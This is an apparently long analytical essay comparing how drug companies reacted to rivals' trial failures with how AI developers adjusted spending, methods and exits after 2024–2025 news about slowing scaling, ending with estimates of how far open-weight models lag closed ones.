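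Their model does help explain changes of method that happen without bad news. If someone improves the fallback in the example from a rate of 0.1 to 0.3, the switching belief rises from 20% to 60%. Firms that were 50% sure of the first method would switch at once, and their combined chance of success would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model before the reports of disappointing pretraining, so its change of method may have been at least partly a response to good news about reasoning.

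## What did drug companies do when a rival's approach failed?

Drug development is a good place to test these models because many of its failures are public. Companies register their clinical trials and often announce when they drop a drug. Outsiders can therefore see which companies were pursuing the same goal, which approach each one took, and what the others did after one failed.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed about 10,600 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project is one drug for one disease, so a drug in trials for two diseases counts twice. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of the projects that reach it win US approval.

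Krieger counted two projects as sharing a market if they targeted the same disease, with diseases sorted into 325 groups from a standard medical classification. Projects counted as sharing a technology if they acted on the same molecule in the body in the same way, for example by blocking the same receptor. Humira blocks one inflammatory protein and treats rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease, so it is one technology in several markets.

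A rival's failure can encourage or discourage a company. It removes a competitor, which makes success more valuable, but it may also be evidence that the approach doesn't work. The first effect should dominate if the rival was targeting the same disease with a different technology. If the rival was using the same technology on a different disease, it wasn't a competitor, so its failure is only evidence against the technology.

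### How often companies gave up

Krieger modelled the rate at which companies dropped their projects as

$$h = h_0 \, e^{\beta_1 M + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 T}$$

Here h₀ is the normal rate for a project of the same age in the same disease. For about six months after a rival fails, M equals 1 if the rival shared only the market, B equals 1 if it shared both the market and the technology, and T equals 1 if it shared only the technology. Otherwise they equal 0. The full model also allows for changes over calendar time. The estimate of β₂ was 0.739, and e^0.739 is 2.09, so the exit rate more than doubled.

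In the table, the last column applies each result to the average exit rate of 1.2% a quarter.

| What the failed project shared | Change in exit rate | Exit rate per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and technology | +109% | 2.5% |
| Technology only | +17% | 1.4% |
| Disease only | No clear change | 1.2% |

Krieger's introduction gives the middle figure as 18%. The paper reports a 23% increase for all same-technology failures combined, although its coefficient of 0.274 implies about 32%.

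These relative changes are large, but few companies dropped their projects to begin with. Over six months, the chance that a company dropped its project rose from about 2% to about 5% after the most relevant kind of failure, so roughly 95% of projects continued, though some of these were inactive. When Krieger also counted projects that never reported any further activity as dropped, the normal exit rate was 4% a quarter and the relative effects were similar. That would put the six-month exit rate after such a failure near 16%, so most companies still continued after a single piece of bad news.

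### Learning or coincidence

Two drugs that work in the same way might fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this and found that exit rates did not rise in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The effect was about as large among projects that had spent no more than six or eight quarters in phase II. The median trial takes ten quarters, so most of those companies can't yet have had their own final results. The effect also remained when Krieger left out projects close to the end of their own trials. Coincidence may still explain a little of it, since independent safety boards can stop a trial early.

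Some companies said they stopped trials because a rival's drug had failed. In 2018 Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

### Giving up an approach, not a goal

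After a rival's drug failed, companies using a different technology against the same disease were on average no more likely to quit, which suggests they didn't take the failure as a sign that the disease was untreatable. Where few rivals were developing drugs for the disease, they became less likely to quit, presumably because losing one competitor out of three matters more than losing one out of thirty. Companies using the failed drug's technology came to doubt it, and became somewhat more likely to drop it even for diseases that drug had not targeted.

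That fits the models of redirection, but it only shows that companies stopped projects after a rival failed. Krieger didn't track budgets, so a company that closed a trial could have put the money into another approach to the same disease, moved it to a different disease or returned it to shareholders. The paper estimates that learning from rivals' failures reallocated more than $2 billion, but that figure only counts the extra months of trials that companies would otherwise have run, not what they spent the money on instead.

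Companies with drugs in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, showed no response to rivals' failures in phase II, probably because they trusted their own evidence more. After a rival's failure in a different disease, the exit rate rose by about 85% among projects with few rivals still using the same technology, and hardly at all among those with many. Krieger suggests that companies with many rivals expected more evidence soon, or found it reassuring that the others were still going. The second explanation matches Moscarini and Squintani's model, and it means that companies could keep pursuing a crowded approach after the evidence stops supporting it.

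### Where the money went

The closest evidence on reinvestment comes from a different kind of setback, a safety warning from the US drug regulator about a drug already on sale. In *Find and Replace*, Krieger, Li and Thakor (2021) studied what companies did after these warnings, using a sample of 607 listed companies between 2000 and 2016, of which 54 received warnings.

The companies that received warnings lost earnings but spent more on research. Compared with other companies, their research spending rose by an amount equal to about 21% of their assets, or 4% of their stock-market value. They responded mostly by buying drugs that other companies had already begun to develop. The chance of such a purchase in a given year rose by about 8 percentage points, from an average of 6%. The extra purchases were in the same disease area as the damaged drug, and the companies did not start more projects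 of their own.

By contrast, rivals that were developing drugs for that disease but had none on sale for it started fewer projects in the area and became slightly more likely to suspend existing ones. They did not raise their total research spending. Krieger and colleagues think these rivals moved on to other diseases.

Their explanation is that the first group had already paid for things that were useful only in that market, such as factories, sales teams and relationships with specialist doctors. Companies without such investments had less reason to stay. Companies' payments to doctors for promoting drugs support this explanation. After a warning, companies cut payments for the affected drug by $846 per doctor per month, but paid the same doctors $290 more to promote their other drugs.

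A warning about a drug on sale differs from the failure of a research approach because it cuts revenue immediately and can put patients off similar drugs. But the study shows that two companies can respond to the same bad news about a market in opposite ways, depending on what each has already built.

### Alzheimer's disease after the amyloid failures

Much of the effort in Alzheimer's research went into drugs against amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but this favoured approach kept failing. According to The Hospitalist, a paper by neurologist Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues found that 99.6% of all Alzheimer's therapies tested between 2002 and 2012 had failed.

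In late 2016 Eli Lilly reported that solanezumab, an antibody that binds to amyloid, had failed in phase III, and its shares fell 10.5% in a day. Several companies were also trying to block BACE, an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid, and Biogen's attempt failed in 2019. Pfizer left Alzheimer's research in January 2018, but Das and Klein note that its competitors stayed. They also describe researchers turning to a hybrid approach that would attack amyloid by raising levels of the brain's chemical messengers, which the established Alzheimer's drug donepezil also raises.

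The field as a whole grew. Companies and universities are testing 35% more drugs in 40% more trials than a decade ago, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026). MedBound Times' *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline growth diverse therapies* counts 158 drugs in 2026, up from 127 in 2024. Drugs against amyloid made up 18% of the total in both years, according to *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline shows impressive growth and diversity*, a release from Cummings's university, UNLV. The number of amyloid drugs therefore rose from roughly 23 to 28, though more than four fifths of the drugs now being tested have other targets.

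One large company quit, and the rest spread out over more approaches to the same disease. Failure was not the only cause, because antibodies against amyloid succeeded in the meantime. Cummings, quoted by BusinessWest, attributes the field's growth partly to that success and partly to a better understanding of the disease. Without those antibodies, the field might have shrunk.

The success of later amyloid antibodies also shows how hard it is to say which approach has failed. Krieger describes solanezumab as a BACE inhibitor, but it is an amyloid antibody, in the same broad class as the drugs that later succeeded. The study's definitions treat amyloid antibodies and BACE inhibitors as different technologies, so the failure of one should mean little for the other. Commentators at the time feared that solanezumab's failure would discredit every drug aimed at amyloid. A company that drew that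 conclusion would have abandoned amyloid before other antibodies against it succeeded.

### Do people stop when theory says they should?

The race models assume that firms calculate a cutoff and stop when they reach it. Economists have tested this assumption in the laboratory with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they may not know. In the simplest version, one option pays a known amount and the other may pay more or never pay at all.

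Hudja and Woods, in *Exploration versus exploitation*, found that people choosing alone between one uncertain option and a safe payment responded in the right direction to changes in the odds and the payment, but typically gave up on the uncertain option too early. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) reports that people with several uncertain options explore too much, picking options that look worse more often than they should. If managers are similar, a company with one doubtful method and a safe business may quit the method too soon, while a company with several doubtful methods may keep switching among them for too long.

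*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) studied how people explore when they can watch each other's results. In some groups, the uncertain option was equally good or bad for everyone, so one person's failure informed the rest. People in those groups explored less and earned more, because they let others take the risk. Often a single person explored while the rest waited. Exploration also declined as failures accumulated, as theory predicts. But nobody in this experiment lost anything when another person succeeded first, so waiting was much less dangerous than it would be in a race for a prize.

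People tend to persist when a prize is at stake. In one version of Deck and Kimbrough's two-round contest, the winner took everything and nobody could see a rival's result. Theory predicted that no one who had failed once would try again, but many did. When successful contestants shared the prize and results were public, their success encouraged others to imitate them. If a good bag gave a three-in-four chance of success, people who had failed were 59 percentage points more likely to try again when their rival had succeeded than when both had failed.

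People may also give less weight to competitors' failures than to their own. Hudja's *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* compared two-person and four-person contests in which everyone knew how many attempts had failed, and participants' behaviour suggested this bias. The stakes were small, and a board with billions at risk should be more careful, though it also has more pride invested in its past decisions.

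### How AI differs from drug development

Krieger could average over thousands of drug projects, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model, so one company's decision can change the whole race. In the drug data, losing a competitor encouraged the remaining companies only when there were few of them to begin with. An AI developer's exit would therefore be more likely than a typical drug company's to encourage the others, unless it also convinced them that their shared approach was hopeless.

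AI companies are also all pursuing the same goal, general-purpose AI. A drug company that gives up on Alzheimer's can move many of the same scientists to cancer research. An AI developer that gives up on general-purpose AI has fewer alternatives, although it can rent out its computers. Developers also resemble the companies in *Find and Replace* that had already invested in their market, because they have customers to serve and want to keep using their data centres and sales staff. For both reasons, a developer whose approach fails is more likely to change its method than to leave the field.

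AI approaches are also harder to tell apart than drug approaches, because drug developers have an agreed way to describe what a drug acts on. Two AI developers that use pretraining and reasoning training in different proportions share most of their technology, so disappointing news about one method might reasonably worry both, or neither.

Drug companies and AI companies differ most in how their failures become known. A drug company usually announces a failed phase III trial, but an AI company may not announce a disappointing training run, because it can still sell the model. Krieger asks whether rumours or hiring could take the place of public failures in other industries. The anonymous reports of November 2024 were signals of this kind, though much weaker than a trial result. If people discount a rival's failures even when an experimenter reports them accurately, AI companies probably gave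 those reports less weight than their own training results.

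## What did AI developers do after bad news about scaling?

AI developers had four pieces of bad news between November 2024 and August 2025: the reports about OpenAI's Orion, the fall in chip shares after DeepSeek released R1, Meta's trouble with its Llama 4 models, and the cool reception of GPT-5. Within two quarters of each, the largest companies' combined spending had risen. Microsoft gave up data-centre sites, but its competitors took over many of them. Few developers stopped training frontier models, and most of the best-known ones that did had stopped before the Orion reports.

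### Spending before and after the news

The four largest spenders on AI infrastructure publish their capital spending every quarter. The table takes its 2024 figures from Fitzgerald, its 2025 figures from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on the same blog, Platformonomics, and its 2026 figures from the companies' plans as of October.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
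| Amazon | $83.9 billion | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $52.5 billion | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

Meta (2026) reports the same 2025 figure in its annual results, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for the 2026 total. Amazon's figures include warehouses and other retail equipment, which made up more than a quarter of its spending in 2025.

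The total grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and the plans imply growth of 73–78% in 2026. Some of the 2026 increase is inflation. In April 2026 Microsoft expected higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend. If the other three companies face similar price rises, the amount of equipment the four buy will grow by closer to 50%.

Quarterly figures show what happened straight after each event. Some of the amounts below follow from the totals and growth rates that Fitzgerald reports.

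| Quarter | News | Spending by the four companies | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Orion reports | $78 billion | +20% |
| Q1 2025 | R1 | $77 billion | 0% |
| Q2 2025 | Llama 4 | $97 billion | +25% |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | $114 billion | +18% |
| Q4 2025 | | $128 billion | +12% |
| Q1 2026 | | $133 billion | +4% |
| Q2 2026 | | $172 billion | +29% |
| Q3 2026 | | $210 billion | +22% |

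Spending was flat in the first quarter of 2025, when R1 came out, but this may have been seasonal rather than a reaction to the news. Spending also barely grew in the first quarter of 2026, and it jumped in the second quarter of both years. Fitzgerald notes that Meta's first-quarter spending dipped in both years and suspects its budgeting process is the reason.

A better test is to compare companies' spending plans from early 2025, when the news was fresh, with what they actually spent. Amazon planned to spend about $105 billion, Google $75 billion and Meta $60–65 billion. Together they spent 22% more than the top of those plans. (Microsoft is excluded because its plans cover financial years that end in June.) Some overshoot is normal. Amazon, for example, spent 12% more in 2024 than it had forecast that October. But companies that were losing confidence would more likely have spent less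 than planned.

### What OpenAI and its rivals did after the Orion reports

The Reuters article that carried Sutskever's doubts, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), reported that researchers at Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were already developing their own versions of the technique behind o1. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had said there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in this kind of work, and he expected OpenAI to be three more steps ahead by the time its rivals caught up.

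Some investors expected the change of method to alter what companies built. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital predicted a move from massive pretraining clusters to "inference clouds", spread-out servers for running models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a second scaling law, for inference, and said it was one reason demand for the company's newest chip was incredibly high.

OpenAI also sought more training capacity. On 21 January 2025, ten weeks after the first report about Orion, it changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could build its own. The companies said in their announcement that this capacity was "primarily for research and training of models", according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (2025). The same day, President Trump promoted a pledge by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to put $500 billion into American AI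 infrastructure, a project called Stargate.

OpenAI changed its method and sought far more computing power at the same time. It may not fulfill everything it pledged, but it did sign large contracts with several suppliers during 2025.

### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft's retreat is the strongest evidence that any large company lost confidence. In 2023 and early 2024, it had leased and built data centres faster than anyone else, mainly for OpenAI. At its peak, Microsoft held more than 60% of the capacity that the big cloud companies had leased in advance.

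Microsoft nearly stopped signing data center leases after the second quarter of 2024, according to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Microsoft also dropped non-binding agreements for several gigawatts of sites and slowed its own construction. In all, it paused more than 3.5 gigawatts that it would otherwise have built by 2028. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

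The public learned of Microsoft's pullback in stages. In December 2024 the company paused the later phases of a large project in Wisconsin. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reported an estimate by TD Cowen analysts that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling two gigawatts in six months. In April 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some early-stage projects, including one in Ohio. O'Brien described this as the latest sign that AI might not need as many powerful computers as people had expected.

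But the leasing freeze began months before the Orion reports, so the reports can't have caused it. Microsoft ran OpenAI's computers, so it might have heard early that Orion was disappointing, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

TD Cowen's analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity than its demand forecast required, mainly because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. The Decoder also cited weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products.

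Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the pause to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said he wanted data centres that could serve many customers and models, and did not want Microsoft to become the host for a single company. He also worried about filling buildings with one generation of chips when the next would need different power and cooling. He said Microsoft still intended to keep increasing its training capacity, which had grown tenfold every 18 months. Nadella was defending the decision a year later, but concern about depending on one customer fits the timing better than doubts about scaling do.

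The race didn't slow down, because other companies took over the data centre capacity. Google took sites abroad, Meta took sites in the United States, and other sites went to Oracle, Amazon and the cloud company CoreWeave. As early as February 2025, analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) called the effect on demand for outside data centres "net neutral".

OpenAI gave its largest orders to Oracle. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft passed up about $150 billion in gross profit, and they blame slow construction and a lack of belief in AI. By late 2025 Microsoft was leasing and building data centers again, and renting computers from smaller cloud companies because it could not get enough capacity fast enough. Other companies could easily conclude that pausing is expensive, whatever the reason.

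### The fall in chip shares after R1

R1 suggested that a developer could build a leading model with much less computing power, and investors feared that the big companies would buy less of it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. According to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost more market value in one day. NBC DFW reported falls of at least 8.7% at Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres that use Nvidia's chips.

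Nvidia praised R1 as a perfect example of test-time scaling, which means using more inference compute. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but its customers' plans supported the claim. Within weeks, Google's parent Alphabet announced its plan to spend $75 billion in 2025, 29% more than Wall Street had expected. Microsoft and Meta executives defended their spending as crucial to staying competitive.

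R1 made reasoning training more attractive to AI developers, but it also showed that a little-known rival could catch up. Neither gave them a reason to quit the race. A developer in a race can use greater efficiency to train a better model or answer more questions with the same chips, whereas investors had assumed that developers need a fixed amount of computing power and would therefore need fewer chips.

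### Meta's response to Llama 4

Meta's setback came from its own models. In April 2025 it released two models in its Llama 4 family, which at first did well on a popular chatbot leaderboard. The Decoder reported that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version instead of the public one. The largest model, Behemoth, was due the same month, but Meta postponed it to June and then to autumn or later because engineers struggled to make it much better, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Capital Brief added that staff questioned whether the improvement over earlier models justified a release.

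Meta invested in developing its own models, although it could have used other companies' models, as many firms do. It paid nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also hired researchers from its rivals, including a large group from Google who worked on reasoning and later stages of training. In the interview with Nadella, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put Meta's spending on talent at more than $20 billion, a figure that probably includes the Scale AI deal.

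Meta spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, up from $11 million the year before. Its research and development costs rose by 31% to $57.4 billion, though this includes work on virtual reality. Its capital spending grew by 84%, faster than at the other three companies. Meta attributed the increase planned for 2026 to the new unit and its core business.

Meta intensified its AI effort and redirected some of it towards reasoning. Like the drug companies that received safety warnings, it bought what it lacked. It already had data centres and billions of users, and could pay for the purchases out of its advertising profits.

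Meta bought people and data to pursue the leaders' method, whereas distant followers in Andrews's model take a long shot. Perhaps Meta did not think it was far enough behind to need one. It could also catch up without learning everything for itself by hiring people who knew the leaders' methods, an option the model does not include.

Bad news about scaling was only part of Meta's motive. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) argue in *Meta Superintelligence* that Meta acted mainly because it had lost its lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, to DeepSeek. Other companies' models were improving while Meta's Behemoth model stalled, so Meta had good reason to blame its own engineering.

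In October 2026, Meta was still spending money on the attempt. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as saying that Muse, its newer family of models, takes a great deal of compute to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

### From GPT-5 to the better news of 2026

GPT-5's reception had no visible effect on spending. The four companies' combined spending was up 76% from a year earlier in the quarter of its release, and up 65% from a year earlier in the next quarter. Most of that equipment must have been ordered before August, so the plans announced early the next year are more informative.

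Those plans were much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet said it would roughly double its capital spending and that Amazon planned $200 billion, well above Wall Street's estimates. Investors were less enthusiastic, according to Platformonomics (2026). Over the following months, the companies raised their combined spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to more than $720 billion.

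The technical news improved in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining recovered, which allows a rough comparison with 2025. Spending grew by 66% in 2025, when people thought pretraining had stalled, and will grow by perhaps 50% in 2026 after the adjustment for prices, or somewhat over 70% without it. Other things changed between the two years, but news about pretraining does not seem to have affected spending much in either direction.

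### Companies that stopped training frontier models

Four start-ups are often cited as having left the race to train large general-purpose models.

| Company | Date | Stated reason or new direction | Who hired its researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | To build custom models for businesses | Microsoft |
| Adept | June 2024 | Building its own models would have meant too much fundraising | Amazon |
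| Character.AI | August 2024 | Many more pretrained models had become available from others | Google |
| 01.AI | December 2024 to January 2025 | Only technology giants could afford very large models | Alibaba |

The first three changed course before the Orion reports. Their reasons had more to do with money and the availability of other companies' models than with whether scaling worked.

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, is the only developer that could have been reacting to the news. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee explains the company's reorganisation, which began in mid-December 2024, when it told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that they would move. Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI, offered jobs to members of the pretraining team and absorbed the infrastructure team into its cloud business. 01.AI would not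 train any model larger than its existing Yi-Lightning model.

Lee did mention Sutskever's view that scaling laws may have reached their limits, and said larger models were becoming prohibitively expensive and bringing diminishing returns. But he denied that the decision came from doubt about scaling laws, and said he saw immense potential in very large models for companies that could afford them. He also said 01.AI had been planning the change for months.

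Cost explains the decision well enough. 01.AI reported revenue of just over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for 2024. According to Hu and Tong, a single large training run could cost tens of millions of dollars. In the exit model, cost was also a likelier reason for quitting than doubt.

Lee's company stayed in business by building on other developers' work, including DeepSeek's. The company expected to earn as much in the first quarter of 2025 as in all of 2024, according to The Decoder. In March, TechNode (2025) reported that Lee expected Chinese model development to consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Lee did not name Moonshot, but Segreto counted it among the seven developers with flagship models in 2026.

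In each of the four cases, a larger competitor hired many of the researchers. The number of companies in the race fell, but many of the people stayed in it with access to more computing power. When Nadella described Microsoft's plan for its own "superintelligence team" in November 2025, the first two leaders he named were co-founders of Inflection.

There may be more than four, since a company can stop training large models without announcing it. But the four known companies were all start-ups without a large business to pay for their research, and none was a leading developer.

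### New laboratories with other approaches

Some investors moved money to laboratories that were trying entirely new methods, as we would expect if bad news had redirected the race towards them. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence told Reuters that it was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

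Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. It develops "world models", which learn how physical surroundings change and how actions affect them, instead of mainly predicting text. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

These are large sums for young companies, but together they equal about 1% of what the four largest spenders invested in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the established companies' advantage, because developing new ideas takes fewer chips than running a service for a billion people. Even so, investors were mostly backing the main approach and putting a small amount into alternatives in case it failed.

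Neither Sutskever nor LeCun started his laboratory simply because of the news. Sutskever founded his company in June 2024, five months before the Orion reports, and LeCun had argued for years that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence. At most, doubts about scaling made it easier for them to raise money.

### Did the news redirect the race?

Developers moved effort from larger pretraining runs to reasoning training, but public reports of bad news about scaling explain little of this shift. OpenAI released o1 before those reports, and its rivals were already working on the same technique. If bad news played a part, it was the results that developers saw privately in their own training runs.

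Many developers also did not believe that scaling had stopped. As Booth reported in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no sign of deviation from scaling laws. That December, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* (2024) dismissed the scare as fear, uncertainty and doubt. Epoch AI director Jaime Sevilla, who had spoken to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that part of the disappointment came from extremely high expectations. Sevilla pointed out that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would need up to a million chips, more than any existing cluster had. A company that trusted the scaling laws could therefore conclude that it hadn't yet built a large enough cluster.

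Drug companies with projects in phase III likewise ignored rivals' failures in phase II. Because so many developers stayed confident, the period is a poor test of what they would do if they were convinced that scaling had failed.

Earlier commitments explain part of the spending. In early 2025 Fitzgerald wrote that the year's spending had been "in process for years", and Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building noticeably. Spending in the first half of 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how companies reacted to the news. Commitments made before November 2024 are a much weaker explanation for 2026, when planned spending is nearly three times the 2024 level. Servers are also quicker to order than buildings, and servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

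Future bad news may take even longer to affect spending. At the end of that quarter, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Some of those commitments are for energy and for equipment it will resell. A change of plans would show up much sooner in new leases and orders than in spending, as it did at Microsoft.

Customer demand is probably the main reason spending kept growing. In 2025 Microsoft pointed to a backlog of signed contracts. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Google presented their results that month. Executives tend to say what investors want to hear, but Amazon and Google do have customers waiting for capacity.

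The effects of demand and redirection are hard to separate, because after the change to reasoning models, developers also needed more chips to serve the same customers. Companies don't publish how they divide their computing power between training and use, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from racing to build the next model.

Demand explains Meta's spending least well. In 2025 Meta had no cloud business to rent out its computers, and Fitzgerald could find no clear plan for earning the money back beyond better advertising and some hopes for personal assistants. Yet Meta increased its spending faster than the other three that year, right after its largest model had disappointed its own engineers.

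## Does slower progress at the frontier bring rivals closer together and make them race harder?

Meta raised its spending after falling behind. A slowdown could lead the whole industry to spend more for a different reason. If the leading companies gain little from more computation, their followers can catch up, and companies that are nearly level may try harder than those that are far apart. But a slowdown might leave the gaps unchanged, and close rivals might decide that winning is no longer worth much.

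### What a slowdown does to a lead

Suppose a leader trains its models with ten times as much computation as a follower. Both use the same methods, and both increase their computation tenfold every 18 months, the pace Nadella gave for Microsoft's training capacity. Until now, each tenfold increase has added 10 points to a model's score on a capability test. Beyond the leader's current level of computation, each tenfold increase adds only 3.

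| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 18 | 113 | 110 | 3 | 18 |
| 36 | 116 | 113 | 3 | 18 |

The lead shrinks by 70% in points but doesn't change in months, because the follower needs the same computation to reach each score and still gets it 18 months later. Customers choosing between two models today care about the lead in points, while a company or government trying to reach some threshold first cares about the lead in months.

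The leader loses its lead in months if it stops improving. Its next 3 points cost ten times as much as the follower's next 10. If the leader decides they aren't worth the money, the follower catches up after 18 months.

Followers can also save time by finding or copying better methods, and this has helped them a great deal. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, within the margin of error of GPT-5's score of 150 less than six months earlier. Moonshot used about one eleventh of the training computation that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 also scored 22 points more than the original GPT-4, using little more than a quarter as much computation.

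### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured open-weight models more often than any other followers, and most of the best open-weight models now come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each open-weight model and the day that open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

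| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | mid-2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

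Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The second figure may be too low, because Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch, compared the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

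The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Open developers may have trained on the public questions, or on tasks much like them. (Some of the private tests may be unfair to open models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies whose software can make a model perform slightly worse.)

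These figures also measure from the date a company releases a model, and companies often have a model for months before that. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 a full 218 days after it finished training the model. The paper puts the delay between Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, its public counterpart, at 114 days. If a leader held its models back for 114 days, a follower that released its own as soon as it had trained them could appear to be three months behind when it was really nearly seven months behind.

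### Did the gaps follow the pace of progress?

If slower progress narrows the gap between rivals, open models should have caught up in the years before 2025, when progress was flat, and fallen back in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining recovered.

The early years fit the idea that slower progress at the frontier brings rivals closer together. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score for that period, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. They say that OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so its followers were trying to catch up with a leader whose models were barely becoming more capable. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that the gap for open models was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

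Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that rivals can get closer even without a slowdown at the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two open models from 2026 lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute warned that open models might not match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. But in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong cyber abilities of the kind Anthropic had first announced five months earlier.

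Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. But the trend is based on only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the boundaries between them. They also measure how long open models take to match the first model of an era. The leaders have moved on by then, so followers can match that first model sooner without getting any closer to the frontier.

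A single release can also change the gap between the best open and closed models a lot, so conclusions about the gap depend heavily on when it is measured. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis as expecting K3.1 Pro to cut the gap from 12 points to 3.

So the pace at the frontier has been at most loosely connected to the gap. In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind closed ones, and he finds that stability remarkable given their developers' much smaller budgets. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he was surprised that closed developers' greater computing power had not widened their lead.

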